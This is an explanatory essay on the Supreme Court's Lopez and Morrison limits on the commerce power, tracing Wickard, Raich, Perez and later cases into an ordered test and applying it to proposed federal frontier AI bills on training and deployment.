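# The Lopez and Morrison limit on the commerce power and federal regulation of frontier AI

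## What did the Supreme Court decide in Lopez and Morrison?

The Lopez and Morrison limit is a rule of United States constitutional law that stops Congress from regulating certain local, non-economic conduct merely because that conduct, added up across the country, affects the national economy. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's decisions in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), about a student who took a gun to school, and *United States v. Morrison* (2000), about a lawsuit over an alleged rape. It matters for artificial intelligence because Congress has no general authority to ban things it thinks dangerous. A federal statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would have to rest on a power listed in the Constitution, most likely the power over interstate commerce.

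### Listed powers and the police power

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it. Most of them are in a fairly short list in Article I, section 8, which includes the powers to coin money, set up post offices, grant patents and raise an army. The states don't need such a list because they hold the police power, the general authority to legislate for health, safety and morals, which lets them outlaw assault or license plumbers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote for the Supreme Court in *Lopez*, started from James Madison's description of federal powers as "few and defined" and state powers as "numerous and indefinite". A popular and sensible federal statute can therefore be void because no listed power supports it, even though every state could pass the same law.

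Most federal regulation of business rests on one of Congress's listed powers, the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, among the states and with the Indian tribes, known as the commerce power. For decades the Court read it narrowly, treating production, manufacturing and mining as local matters. In 1895 it held that the Sherman Antitrust Act did not reach a combination that controlled some 98 percent of the country's sugar refining, reasoning that refining was manufacture and that commerce began only afterwards. The Court also let Congress regulate activities with "direct" effects on commerce but not those with only "indirect" effects. It moved away from these distinctions in 1937, when it upheld the National Labor Relations Act in *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* and accepted that the reach of the commerce power was a question of degree. But it warned against extending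 the power to effects so remote that nothing would remain local.

In *Lopez*, Rehnquist sorted the modern cases into three categories. First, Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the routes along which trade moves, and keep them clear of harmful uses. Second, it may regulate and protect the instrumentalities of interstate commerce, and people and things travelling in it, even when the threat comes from inside one state. The standard examples are laws against wrecking aircraft and stealing from interstate shipments. Third, it may regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. Earlier opinions had been inconsistent about whether any effect was enough, and the Court in *Lopez* required a substantial one. Congress need not show such an effect for the first two categories, so it matters a good deal whether computer networks and cloud services belong in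 them. The gun law in *Lopez* and the right to sue in *Morrison* did not fit either category, so the Court judged both under the substantial effects test.

### Filburn's wheat

That test reaches so far because courts judge an act by the combined effect of all similar acts, an approach called aggregation. The leading example is the Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, raised some winter wheat each year. He sold part of the crop, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour for the household and kept the rest for seed. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938, which aimed to steady wheat prices by controlling supply, officials allotted him 11.1 acres for his 1941 crop. He sowed 23, and the government claimed a penalty of $117.11 on the 239 bushels from the extra acres.

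The case was hard because the quota covered everything a farmer harvested, including what he and his animals ate. Filburn argued that growing and consuming wheat on one farm were local acts whose effect on commerce was at most indirect. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court, conceded that no earlier decision had let Congress regulate production where no part of the product was meant for interstate trade. But he concluded that if an activity had a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce, Congress could regulate it "whatever its nature", even when it was local and did not itself count as commerce.

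Farmers who cooperated with the federal program received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, while the world price was 40 cents, and a gap that wide could not last unless supply was controlled. Wheat that a farmer grows for himself still threatens the higher price. If prices rise, he may decide to sell it, which pushes them back down. If he never sells it, he eats it and buys less wheat from others. Filburn's 239 bushels were too few to move the national market either way. But if, hypothetically, 100,000 farmers had each done what he did, the surplus would have been 23.9 million bushels, which would have seriously weakened the limit on supply. The Court therefore considered the whole class of such farmers. It wrote that Filburn's share, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial," in a sentence Rehnquist later quoted in the Supreme Court's *Lopez* opinion.

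The decision in *Wickard v. Filburn* was unanimous, according to Teaching American History's teaching edition of the opinion. The difficulty with the reasoning is that almost nothing people do is trivial once everybody does it, so a court that may always add up individual cases will nearly always find a national effect.

Courts in the following decades also deferred to Congress. Under rational basis review, judges asked only whether Congress could reasonably have thought an activity affected commerce, not whether it actually did. Under this standard, the Court upheld the Civil Rights Act of 1964 against challenges from a motel and a restaurant, and in 1971 it upheld a federal criminal ban on loan-sharking that covered purely local loans. The dissenters in *Lopez* later relied heavily on all three cases.

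### A gun at Edison High School

On March 10, 1992, Alfonso Lopez, a twelfth-grade student, arrived at Edison High School in San Antonio, Texas, with a concealed .38-caliber handgun and five bullets. Acting on an anonymous tip, school staff confronted him, and he admitted that he had the gun. Texas police arrested him under a state law against firearms on school premises. The state case ended the next day, when federal agents charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a crime to knowingly possess a firearm on school grounds or within 1,000 feet of them. A judge found Lopez guilty and sentenced him to six months in prison and two years of supervised release. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the conviction, and on April 26, 1995, the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four that Congress had exceeded its power. Teaching American History's *US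 v. Lopez* describes the ruling as the first in over fifty years to strike down a significant federal law under the Commerce Clause.

The government had made two arguments to connect a gun near a school with interstate commerce. The "costs of crime" argument was that guns may lead to violence, that insurance spreads the expense of violence over the whole population, and that people stop travelling to places they think unsafe. The "national productivity" argument was that guns disrupt teaching, and badly taught pupils become less productive workers.

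Each link is plausible, and Rehnquist did not really dispute them as facts. He objected that the same links would support a federal law on almost anything. The government admitted at oral argument that its reasoning on crime would let Congress regulate all violent crime and any activity that might lead to it. The productivity reasoning would cover marriage, divorce and child custody, which also affect how productive people are. And if Congress could ban things that disturb learning, it could surely regulate learning itself and write a national curriculum for local schools. Rehnquist wrote that the Court was "hard pressed to posit any activity by an individual" that would remain outside federal control. Accepting the argument would in effect give Congress the police power.

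That left him to explain why Filburn had lost and Lopez should win. The Supreme Court answered that Filburn's conduct was economic. He ran a farm, his wheat competed with wheat on the market, and the Act that penalized him regulated that market. A student who carries a gun into school takes part in no market. Rehnquist reviewed the cases in which the Court had upheld federal control of local conduct (coal mining, loan-sharking, restaurants, hotels, wheat) and found economic activity in each. He also noted that the gun ban was not an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity that would be undercut if Congress left local conduct alone. The Court based much of its 2005 decision in *Gonzales v. Raich* on that qualification.

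Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, called the Lopez holding "necessary though limited". He thought the legal system had too much at stake in the settled law to reopen it, and he accepted that Congress may regulate commercial life on the assumption of a single national market. He voted against the gun law because neither the people nor the conduct it covered were commercial, and because it intruded on education, which the states had traditionally run. Over forty states already banned guns on or near school grounds. By contrast, Justice Clarence Thomas, writing only for himself, urged the Court to rethink the substantial effects test in a later case. He argued that in the founding period "commerce" meant selling, buying and bartering, and transport for those purposes, as distinct from farming and manufacture. The majority needed Kennedy's and O'Connor's votes, so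 their narrower account is the safer guide to what five justices agreed on in 1995.

### Brzonkala's lawsuit

Christy Brzonkala enrolled at Virginia Tech in the fall of 1994. She alleged that Antonio Morrison and James Crawford, two members of the football team, raped her that September within half an hour of meeting her. Morrison admitted at a university hearing that he had sexual contact with her after she had twice told him no, and the committee suspended him for two semesters. A second hearing, under a different policy, imposed the same penalty but changed the offense from sexual assault to "using abusive language". The provost then set the suspension aside as excessive. Brzonkala learned from a newspaper that Morrison was coming back, and she left the university.

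In December 1995 she sued under the Violence Against Women Act of 1994. One section of the Act let victims of violent crimes motivated by gender sue their attackers for damages in federal or state court, even if no prosecutor had brought charges. The lower courts held that her complaint met the section's requirements but that Congress lacked the power to enact it. On May 15, 2000, the Supreme Court agreed, with the same five justices in the majority as in *Lopez*.

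Congress passed the Act before the Court decided *Lopez*, but it had already gathered the kind of evidence whose absence counted against the gun law. Justice David Souter, in dissent, reviewed the record, which included four years of hearings with physicians, law professors, survivors, police and businesses, reports from task forces in 21 states, and eight reports by Congress and its committees. One Senate report estimated that violent crime against women cost at least $3 billion a year, and a later one put the health care, criminal justice and other social costs of domestic violence at between $5 billion and $10 billion. According to another report, almost half of rape victims lost their jobs or had to quit. Congress concluded that the violence kept women from interstate travel and employment, lowered national productivity, raised medical costs, and reduced both the supply of interstate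 goods and the demand for them.

Rehnquist, writing again for the majority, gave two reasons why the findings did not save the law. First, judges ultimately decide whether an activity affects commerce enough to fall under federal power, so Congress cannot settle the question by declaration. Second, the findings relied on reasoning the Court had already rejected, which traced a violent crime to every distant effect on employment, production, transit or consumption. He added that gender-motivated violence is only one part of all violent crime, so its total effect on the economy must be smaller. If that effect were enough to bring in the commerce power, the effect of all violent crime would be too, and Congress could regulate murder anywhere in the country.

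More data showing that violence costs the economy money would not have helped, because stronger proof would have applied more plainly to every kind of violence. The government and Brzonkala also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which lets Congress enforce equal protection of the laws. The majority held that the amendment restrains states and their officials, while the Act let victims sue private attackers.

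### Four considerations and an open question

In *Morrison*, the Supreme Court identified four considerations that had contributed to its decision in *Lopez*. The main one was whether the conduct was economic, and Rehnquist described the non-economic, criminal nature of gun possession as central to *Lopez*.

He also looked for a jurisdictional element, a part of a statute that requires prosecutors or plaintiffs to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. For example, an older federal law punished felons who received, possessed or transported a firearm "in commerce or affecting commerce", and in 1971 the Court overturned a conviction under it because the government had proved possession but not the link. Congress put no such element in the school-zone law or in the right to sue. The Court said that one would have lent support to either statute, but not that it would have been enough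 to save it.

The Court also considers congressional findings, which Congress need not make but which can help a judge see an effect on commerce that is not obvious. Finally, it considers how remote the link is between the conduct and its effect on commerce. In both cases, the Court objected to the long chain of cause and effect.

Rehnquist assigned these factors no weights and did not say how to treat a statute that satisfies some and fails others. The two cases differed markedly only on findings, where *Lopez* had none and *Morrison* had many, but the outcome was the same. This suggests that findings alone cannot save a statute regulating non-economic conduct that is only remotely connected with trade. Neither case involved a non-economic activity regulated through a jurisdictional element, or one with a short and obvious link to an interstate market.

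The holding of *Morrison* is narrower than its reputation. The majority held that Congress may not regulate "non-economic, violent criminal conduct" solely because of the combined effect of such crimes on interstate commerce. The holding is limited to violent crime that is non-economic. Rehnquist called the suppression of violent crime the best example of the police power that the founders left with the states. The holding also applies only when the combined effect is the law's sole support, so Congress can still regulate violence aimed at the channels or instrumentalities of interstate commerce or at goods moving in it.

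In *Morrison*, the Supreme Court wrote that it "need not adopt a categorical rule" against adding up the effects of non-economic conduct on interstate commerce. In the same sentence, it observed that its cases had so far upheld commerce-power regulation of activity inside a state only where that activity was economic. This observation can be read as a strong hint or as a description of past cases, but it is not a holding, so *Morrison* does not establish that Congress may never add up the effects of non-economic acts.

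*Lopez* partly fills the gap, because the crime there was possession and nobody fired the gun. Rehnquist wrote that having a gun in a local school zone was "in no sense an economic activity" that might affect commerce through repetition elsewhere. But the school setting also mattered in that case, especially to Kennedy and O'Connor. Neither opinion settles how a court should treat conduct that is non-economic, non-violent and outside the fields the states have traditionally governed. Private experiments with powerful software might well be conduct of that kind, though that is an inference by analogy from cases about guns and assaults.

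### The dissenters' case against the line

Justices John Paul Stevens, David Souter, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer dissented in both cases. In the main *Lopez* dissent, Breyer cited studies reporting that 4 percent of American high school students carried a gun to school at least occasionally, and that 12 percent of students in urban high schools had been shot at. He also noted that schools spent $230 billion in 1990, in an economy of $5.5 trillion, and that employers increasingly chose where to locate based on the education of the workforce. He argued that Congress could rationally conclude that guns in schools did substantial harm to commerce, and that under the Court's own precedents the inquiry should have ended there.

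Breyer's best argument was that the word "economic" could not set the limit the majority wanted. Jackson had upheld the penalty on Filburn whether or not growing wheat for home use counted as commerce. Turning away a Black customer and using force on a debtor were not commercial acts either, but in the civil rights and loan-sharking cases the Court had looked at their effects. Breyer also could not see how judges would apply the majority's distinction to schools. He asked whether it would matter that a school taught vocational classes, was private, or ran for profit under a city voucher plan. He saw no principled reason to treat two local activities differently when they had identical effects on interstate commerce. He also warned of uncertainty about other federal laws, since more than a hundred sections used the words "affecting commerce" to define their scope.

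Rehnquist conceded the uncertainty, but replied that it comes with any system of listed powers that courts enforce and could be removed only by giving up the list. Breyer had offered family law and some aspects of education as possible limits on Congress. Rehnquist thought Breyer's reasoning would let Congress regulate both, and that Breyer could not name any activity that states may regulate and Congress may not. He argued that if schools are commercial because they prepare children for work, so is raising children at home. He wrote that any activity can look commercial if it is described generally enough. That is a fair criticism of Breyer, but it is awkward for the majority, whose own test also depends on how generally a judge describes the conduct.

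Souter's dissent in *Morrison* recalled that before 1937 the Court had tried to exclude manufacturing, mining and activities with "indirect" effects from the commerce power, and had abandoned those categories after what he called a near-tragedy. He thought excluding "non-economic" activity repeated the mistake, now for the sake of federalism instead of laissez-faire. If the bread Filburn did not buy could count as affecting interstate commerce, he reasoned, so could the 2,000 to 4,000 women a year who died from domestic abuse and the 100,000 or more rape victims who lost their jobs. Souter would have left the balance between Washington and the states to politics, where he thought the states could protect their own interests. Thirty-six states had filed a brief supporting the Act, and only one had sided with Morrison.

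The Act gave federal courts no jurisdiction over state-law claims for divorce, alimony or child custody. Rehnquist, writing for the majority, took this as a sign that members of Congress saw that the theory behind the Act would also let them regulate family law. In his view, the Constitution limits the commerce power whether or not Congress chooses to restrain itself.

The dissenters have the stronger argument about the history of *Wickard*, since Jackson plainly did not rest that decision on the economic character of home-grown wheat. The majority has the stronger argument that the commerce power needs some limit, because neither Breyer nor Souter produced a test that would stop Congress from regulating anything except an activity with no real effect on commerce. Souter doubted that the new rule would last, but it has. The rule depends on the word "economic," which the majority in *Lopez*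 and *Morrison* never defined. The Court defined it in *Gonzales v. Raich*, a case about marijuana that patients grew and used at home.

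## When may Congress reach local conduct that is never bought or sold?

Angel Raich and Diane Monson, two Californians with serious medical conditions, relied on marijuana to function each day. Monson grew her own, and Raich got hers free from two caregivers who grew it locally. Other medicines had failed both women, and Raich's doctor believed that going without marijuana could kill her, according to Justia's reprint of the opinions in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). California had allowed this use since voters approved the Compassionate Use Act in 1996, but federal law banned it.

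On August 15, 2002, county deputies and agents of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration came to Monson's home. The deputies concluded that her six plants were legal under state law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed them anyway. The two women sued to stop the government from enforcing the Controlled Substances Act against them, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for them, relying heavily on *Lopez* and *Morrison*. On June 6, 2005, the Supreme Court set that ruling aside by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had dissented in both earlier cases, wrote for five justices. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result for his own reasons. He and Kennedy had voted against the federal laws in *Lopez* and *Morrison*, and their votes decided the case.

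The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sets up what Stevens called a closed system, in which nobody may make, distribute or possess a listed drug except as the Act allows. It sorts drugs into five schedules by medical use, potential for abuse and effects on the body, and requires those who handle them to register with the government, keep records and guard against diversion to illegal buyers. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, which left approved research as its only lawful use. Raich and Monson conceded that the Act as a whole was a valid use of the commerce power. They argued only that Congress could not apply it to marijuana that patients grew and used at home, within one state, under that state's medical rules.

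### Stevens's two grounds

Stevens gave two reasons for rejecting this argument, though his opinion does not clearly separate them. One is that home growing was economic. To decide what counts as economic, he used a definition from a 1966 dictionary: "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities." Growing marijuana is production and smoking it is consumption. Marijuana also had a large national market, on which Americans spent an estimated $10.5 billion in 2000. Because home growing was economic, the Court could add up the effects of everyone who did it.

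The reasoning then follows *Wickard*. Marijuana is fungible (one batch can stand in for another), so strong demand in the illegal market is likely to draw home-grown supplies into it. Congress regulated wheat to steady its price and marijuana to wipe out the trade, but Stevens thought this difference had no constitutional importance, because the power to regulate commerce in a product includes the power to prohibit it. Raich and Monson pointed out that Filburn ran a commercial farm while they sold nothing. Stevens replied that the Court in *Wickard* had not treated the wheat Filburn kept for his own household as part of his commercial business. On this view, an activity can be economic even if the person doing it never trades, as long as others buy and sell the product across state lines.

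The other ground depends on the statute, and it seems to hold even if growing a plant for oneself is not economic activity. Congress may regulate the interstate drug market, up to banning it. Marijuana grown locally looks the same as marijuana from another state, and growers with a surplus have a reason to sell it. An exemption for home growers would therefore leave what Stevens called "a gaping hole" in the Act. *Lopez* had left this ground open by mentioning larger regulations of economic activity. Stevens contrasted the school gun ban, a brief statute on a single subject, with the marijuana ban, which was one part of a long and detailed statute.

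Stevens also doubted that California could keep medical marijuana separate from the rest of the marijuana trade. Doctors could recommend it for any illness it relieved, with no fixed dose or duration. Oakland, where Raich lived, let a patient keep up to three pounds, nearly 20 times what she used in a week. Even if California's law worked perfectly, he said, it could not reduce Congress's power, because valid federal law overrides state law.

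Rational basis review applies at different points in the two arguments. In the argument about economic activity, Stevens decided for himself, using a dictionary definition, that growing marijuana is economic. He then deferred to Congress on whether all home growers together substantially affect the interstate market. In the argument about the scheme, deference covers nearly everything, because the dispute is about whether an exemption would undercut the Act, and Stevens gave Congress's judgment on that point "a strong presumption of validity".

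The Court in *Raich* did not require Congress to make a specific finding about medical marijuana. It accepted Congress's general findings that local possession and distribution of drugs add to the interstate traffic and that local drugs cannot be distinguished from interstate ones. This is hard to reconcile with *Morrison*, where a far larger congressional record was not enough. The best explanation is that judges defer to Congress about effects on interstate commerce only once the conduct has qualified as economic or as part of a broader regulatory scheme, and the violence in *Morrison* was neither.

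Stevens added that banning possession of a product is a common way to regulate trade in it. In a footnote he cited federal bans on possessing eagles, biological weapons, nuclear material, certain plastic explosives and contraband cigarettes. No one had challenged those laws in *Raich*, so the footnote suggests that five justices assumed the bans were valid, but it is not a holding that they are.

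### Scalia's route

Scalia thought the usual list of three categories misleading. Channels, instrumentalities and goods in transit are part of interstate commerce itself, but activities in the third category only affect it. He therefore traced the power to regulate those activities partly to the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress choose means for carrying out its listed powers.

In Scalia's account, the clause supports two kinds of law about local conduct. Congress may remove obstacles to interstate commerce or restrict things that stimulate it, which is the substantial effects test that *Lopez* and *Morrison* limited. Congress may also do what is needed to make its regulation of an interstate market effective, and in that case, he wrote, the local conduct need not be economic or substantially affect commerce. A court asks only whether the means are "reasonably adapted" to a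 legitimate end under the commerce power. His best precedent was *United States v. Darby* (1941), which upheld federal wage and hour standards for workers making goods for interstate trade. The Court also let Congress require employers to keep records, even of transactions inside one state, without asking whether the record-keeping affected commerce.

Unlike Stevens, Scalia classed simple possession of marijuana as non-economic, but he called the point immaterial. He reasoned that Congress had set out to eliminate the interstate market in Schedule I drugs and that home-grown marijuana is "never more than an instant from the interstate market", so banning it was a reasonable means to that end.

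Scalia limited his approach to measures that make a real regulation of an interstate market effective. The measures must also respect state sovereignty, so Congress cannot, for example, order state officials to carry out a federal program. He did not think this approach would have saved the law in *Lopez*, because he found it hard to imagine a regulation of the national gun market that would need a ban on guns within 1,000 feet of schools and nowhere else. That seems right, and it means a court following Scalia has to look at how a ban fits the market rules around it.

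Scalia's opinion does not bind lower courts, because Stevens had five votes without him. It is still the clearest argument that Congress may regulate non-economic local conduct, and the majority opinion does not contradict it. Stevens relied on the same passage in *Lopez* and quoted the Necessary and Proper Clause when he explained why the Act was valid.

### The dissents

O'Connor, dissenting in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), thought the case was no different from *Lopez* and *Morrison*. She called the majority's definition of economic activity "breathtaking" because most things people buy have a home-made substitute, such as home care for daycare or a game of charades for a movie ticket. If making such substitutes is economic activity, she argued, then nearly all productive activity is, and Congress has the police power that the Court had refused to give it in both earlier cases. In her view,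 *Wickard* did not go so far, because the wheat law had exempted small plantings. She accepted that Congress sometimes needs a zero-tolerance rule that covers small quantities for personal use, but said the government had to show that need and had not done so in this case.

Justice O'Connor objected that the Court had weaker evidence than in *Wickard*. There the parties had agreed on a summary of the wheat industry that showed consumption on farms might vary the amount sent to market by as much as 20 percent. For marijuana the Court had only the Act's general declarations, none of them about marijuana in particular. The government cited an estimate of more than 100,000 medical users in California but never said what share of the national market they represented.

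O'Connor also objected that if Congress can regulate local conduct by placing it inside a broad statute, *Lopez* is "nothing more than a drafting guide", and Congress could have saved the school gun ban by outlawing the transfer or possession of guns anywhere in the nation. Congress would then have a reason to write broader laws than it needs. Stevens answered that political checks would usually prevent this, and that nobody had suggested the drug law was an evasion. His answer does not settle what a court should do with a statute that does look like an evasion.

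To keep Congress from defining the conduct, O'Connor would have asked whether objective markers separated one kind of conduct from another. Federal and state laws both distinguished medical from recreational drug use, so she would have judged home-grown medical marijuana by itself. Stevens had the stronger argument, because a medical purpose matters to drug policy but doesn't make a plant any more or less commercial. He said that if growing a drug for oneself is beyond Congress's reach, it is beyond reach whatever the purpose, and home-grown drugs of every kind would escape federal control.

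Justice Clarence Thomas went further, keeping to the narrow meaning of "commerce" he had proposed in *Lopez*, which left growing a plant for oneself outside the clause. He accepted that a general ban on local marijuana might be a suitable means of stopping the interstate trade, but he saw no "obvious, simple, and direct relation" between that goal and a ban applied to state-licensed patients. The majority's definition of economic activity, he wrote, would let the federal government regulate "quilting bees, clothes drives, and potluck suppers". He wanted to abandon the substantial effects test as an independent rule and require that any regulation of local conduct be necessary and proper to regulating interstate commerce.

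### The loan shark and the class of activities

Raich and Monson wanted an exception for people like themselves, and a 1971 decision about loan-sharking shows why that is difficult to get. Perez lent $1,000 to Miranda, who had opened a butcher shop, to be repaid at $105 a week for 14 weeks. He kept raising the payments, lent Miranda $2,000 more, and eventually demanded $1,000 a week. Miranda sold the shop. Perez threatened to put him and his family in the hospital, and suggested that he steal or sell drugs to get the money. A jury convicted Perez under a federal law against extortionate lending that did not require prosecutors to prove any link to interstate commerce. He argued that the whole affair was local.

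Justice William Douglas, writing for eight justices in *Perez v. United States* (1971), upheld the conviction because Congress had evidence that loan-sharking as a whole affected interstate commerce. A House report estimated that organized crime took more than $350 million a year from poor Americans through loan-sharking, and a presidential commission called loan-sharking its second-largest source of revenue. Douglas held that once a class of activities falls within federal power, courts may not "excise, as trivial, individual instances" of it. Prosecutors therefore did not have to connect Miranda's loan with any interstate gang.

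Under this rule a defendant gains nothing by proving that his own conduct was small, isolated or harmless to commerce, because he may be an exception within a class that Congress can regulate. He can argue only that he belongs to a different class, an argument the Ninth Circuit accepted when it ruled for Raich and Monson. But Congress chooses the class when it writes the statute, and Stevens asked only whether Congress had acted rationally in refusing to carve out a smaller one. A facial challenge, the kind that succeeded in *Lopez* and *Morrison*, instead attacks the definition of the class itself, a difference Stevens called "pivotal".

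Thomas thought it implausible that judges could strike down a whole section of federal law but could not take the milder step of removing a few of its applications, especially when Congress had provided that the rest of the drug Act should stand if a court struck out part. He has a point as a matter of logic, but the majority still allowed as-applied challenges if the challenger could show that no reasonable legislator would have put them in the class, which few people can do.

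Justice Potter Stewart, the only dissenter in *Perez*, saw no rational distinction between loan-sharking and other local crime. He wrote that all crime is a national problem and that interstate business suffers from almost all of it. The majorities in *Lopez* and *Morrison* later reasoned in much the same way, but they left *Perez* in place as a case about economic activity.

### Doing nothing, and robbing a drug dealer

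After *Raich*, the Supreme Court put one clear limit on the commerce power. The Affordable Care Act required nearly all Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that the Commerce Clause did not authorize this requirement but upheld it as a tax. Chief Justice John Roberts reached the Commerce Clause conclusion in a part of his opinion that no other justice joined, and the four dissenters reached it separately, so five justices agreed that Congress may regulate activity but may not compel people to take part in it.

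In *The Power to Regulate Commerce*, a Congressional Research Service report, Kenneth Thomas (2014) read the decision as limiting the clause to people who have already chosen to engage in a commercial activity. That is slightly too narrow, since Congress could ban Monson's plants even though growing them was not a commercial choice in the ordinary sense. The government had also argued that the insurance requirement was essential to the Act's wider reforms, much like the comprehensive scheme argument in *Raich*. Roberts rejected this because the requirement reached people who were otherwise outside Congress's authority. A comprehensive scheme can therefore cover local acts, but it cannot justify an order to someone who has done nothing.

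Four years later the Court decided how *Raich* applies to a statute with a jurisdictional element. Anthony Taylor belonged to a Virginia gang that robbed drug dealers in their homes. In two robberies in 2009, the gang took jewelry, $40, three cell phones and one marijuana cigarette. Prosecutors charged Taylor under the Hobbs Act, which punishes robbery that affects commerce "in any way or degree" and defines commerce to include all commerce over which the United States has jurisdiction. The trial judge barred him from introducing evidence that his victims might have sold only marijuana grown in Virginia.

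In *Taylor v. United States* (2016), the Court affirmed Taylor's convictions by seven votes to one. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that if *Raich* lets Congress regulate the local marijuana trade, then a robber who targets a dealer's drugs or drug money affects commerce that Congress may regulate. Prosecutors still had to prove the commerce element beyond a reasonable doubt, but they could do so by showing that Taylor had targeted a drug dealer. They did not have to show that the drugs had crossed or would cross a state line, or that the robberies had any effect on the market.

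Robbery is a violent crime, and *Morrison* had refused to add up the effects of non-economic violent crime. Alito dealt with this by describing "the activity at issue" as the sale of marijuana, which is plainly economic, although Taylor had sold none. Thomas, dissenting, objected that this approach would let Congress regulate any robbery. He also thought that *Raich* was not enough, because it had established only that Congress had a rational basis for believing that home-grown marijuana affected the market, which is much less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

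The majority's reasoning extends further than its holding, which Alito confined to defendants who target drug dealers for drugs or drug money. He left open what prosecutors must prove when the victim is some other business or person, and noted that nobody had asked the Court to reconsider *Raich*. *Taylor* does establish that a jurisdictional element may require very little proof if the crime is aimed at a market Congress already controls.

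### An ordered test

No court has reduced these decisions to a checklist, but the test below puts them in a workable order. It starts from the settled rule, stated in *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (Hickey, Adkins and colleagues, 2023), another Congressional Research Service report, that Congress may regulate economic activity inside one state if, in the aggregate, that activity substantially affects interstate commerce. The test applies only to acts, since Congress may not use the commerce power to compel activity, and only where a law does not already rest on the channels or instrumentalities of interstate commerce. Many statutes regulate several acts, and the test must be applied to each one separately.

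1. **Is the act economic?** Under *Raich*, producing, distributing or consuming a commodity that has an interstate market is economic, even if the person never sells it. A court will then add up all similar acts and ask only whether Congress could reasonably have thought their combined effect substantial. The challenger's own small contribution doesn't matter.
2. **If not, is the ban part of a scheme?** There must be a genuine regulation of an interstate market, and Congress must have had a reasonable basis for thinking that an exemption for the local act would undercut it. Scalia said outright that this covers non-economic acts; the majority implied it. A ban with no working connection to the market rules, like the one in *Lopez*, gets no help here.
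3. **If neither, is there a jurisdictional element?** If prosecutors must prove a link to interstate commerce in each case, the statute may be valid for the cases in which they can prove it. How hard that is depends on the wording of the element and, after *Taylor*, on whether the defendant's target was itself part of a market that Congress may regulate. Without such an element, a law that has failed the first two questions is in the same position as the gun ban in *Lopez* and the right to sue in *Morrison*, and a court would probably strike it down.

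## Which acts would federal frontier AI bills regulate?

A court must decide which act it is judging before it can apply this test, and the outcome often depends on how it describes that act. In *Taylor*, the relevant activity was the sale of marijuana, not the robbery. A judge could similarly describe a training run as the manufacture of a product or as arithmetic on a company's own computers, and a federal law would be much easier to uphold under the first description. Congress can settle part of the argument in advance in how it describes the act, the people who must comply and the link to commerce.

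Four proposals include most of the acts that federal frontier AI bills would regulate. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 in June 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. None had become law by December 2026. The three introduced bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

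In July 2026, lawmakers in both chambers also proposed mandatory testing before release, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In October, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee issued a framework, and Politico published a bill that the AI company Anthropic had drafted. A court would ask the same questions about any of these proposals.

### Training a model

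Hawley and Blumenthal's bill can apply before a model exists. It concerns "advanced" systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. A covered developer is a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and taking steps to start a training run is enough to qualify. These requirements would not prohibit training, but every covered developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

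The interstate commerce requirement is a jurisdictional element, so the government would have to prove that each defendant's system was for use in interstate commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal took their definition of the phrase from section 921 of title 18, which defines terms for the federal gun laws. It covers commerce between a place in one state and any place outside that state, but not commerce between two places in the same state that passes through another. A developer who served only customers in its own state might therefore fall outside the bill even if the data crossed a state line on the way, though no leading AI company limits its sales like that.

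The element also narrows the bill. Congress usually writes "affecting commerce" when it wants to use its whole power, and in *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001) the Supreme Court read the words "in commerce" as reaching less far. A company that does business nationwide but trains a model only for its own researchers could argue that the model is not for use in interstate commerce, and that the company has no obligations to the Department until it plans to sell access. The bill does not directly address that argument.

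Obernolte and Trahan's draft uses training to determine who has duties. It defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and other substantial changes. A "large" frontier developer had more than $500 million in gross revenue that year. The draft's rules for these developers don't forbid training runs or require permission for them.

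Sanders and Casar's bill would pause work, including training, on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the other two texts (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a federal charter to develop or sell such systems.

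### Releasing a model and selling access

The ban on deployment in Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act is the bill's closest equivalent to a licensing rule. Nobody could deploy an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" without first complying with the duties to join the program and supply information. The bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. The definition expressly includes open-source release, so it covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, as well as paid services. A violator would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

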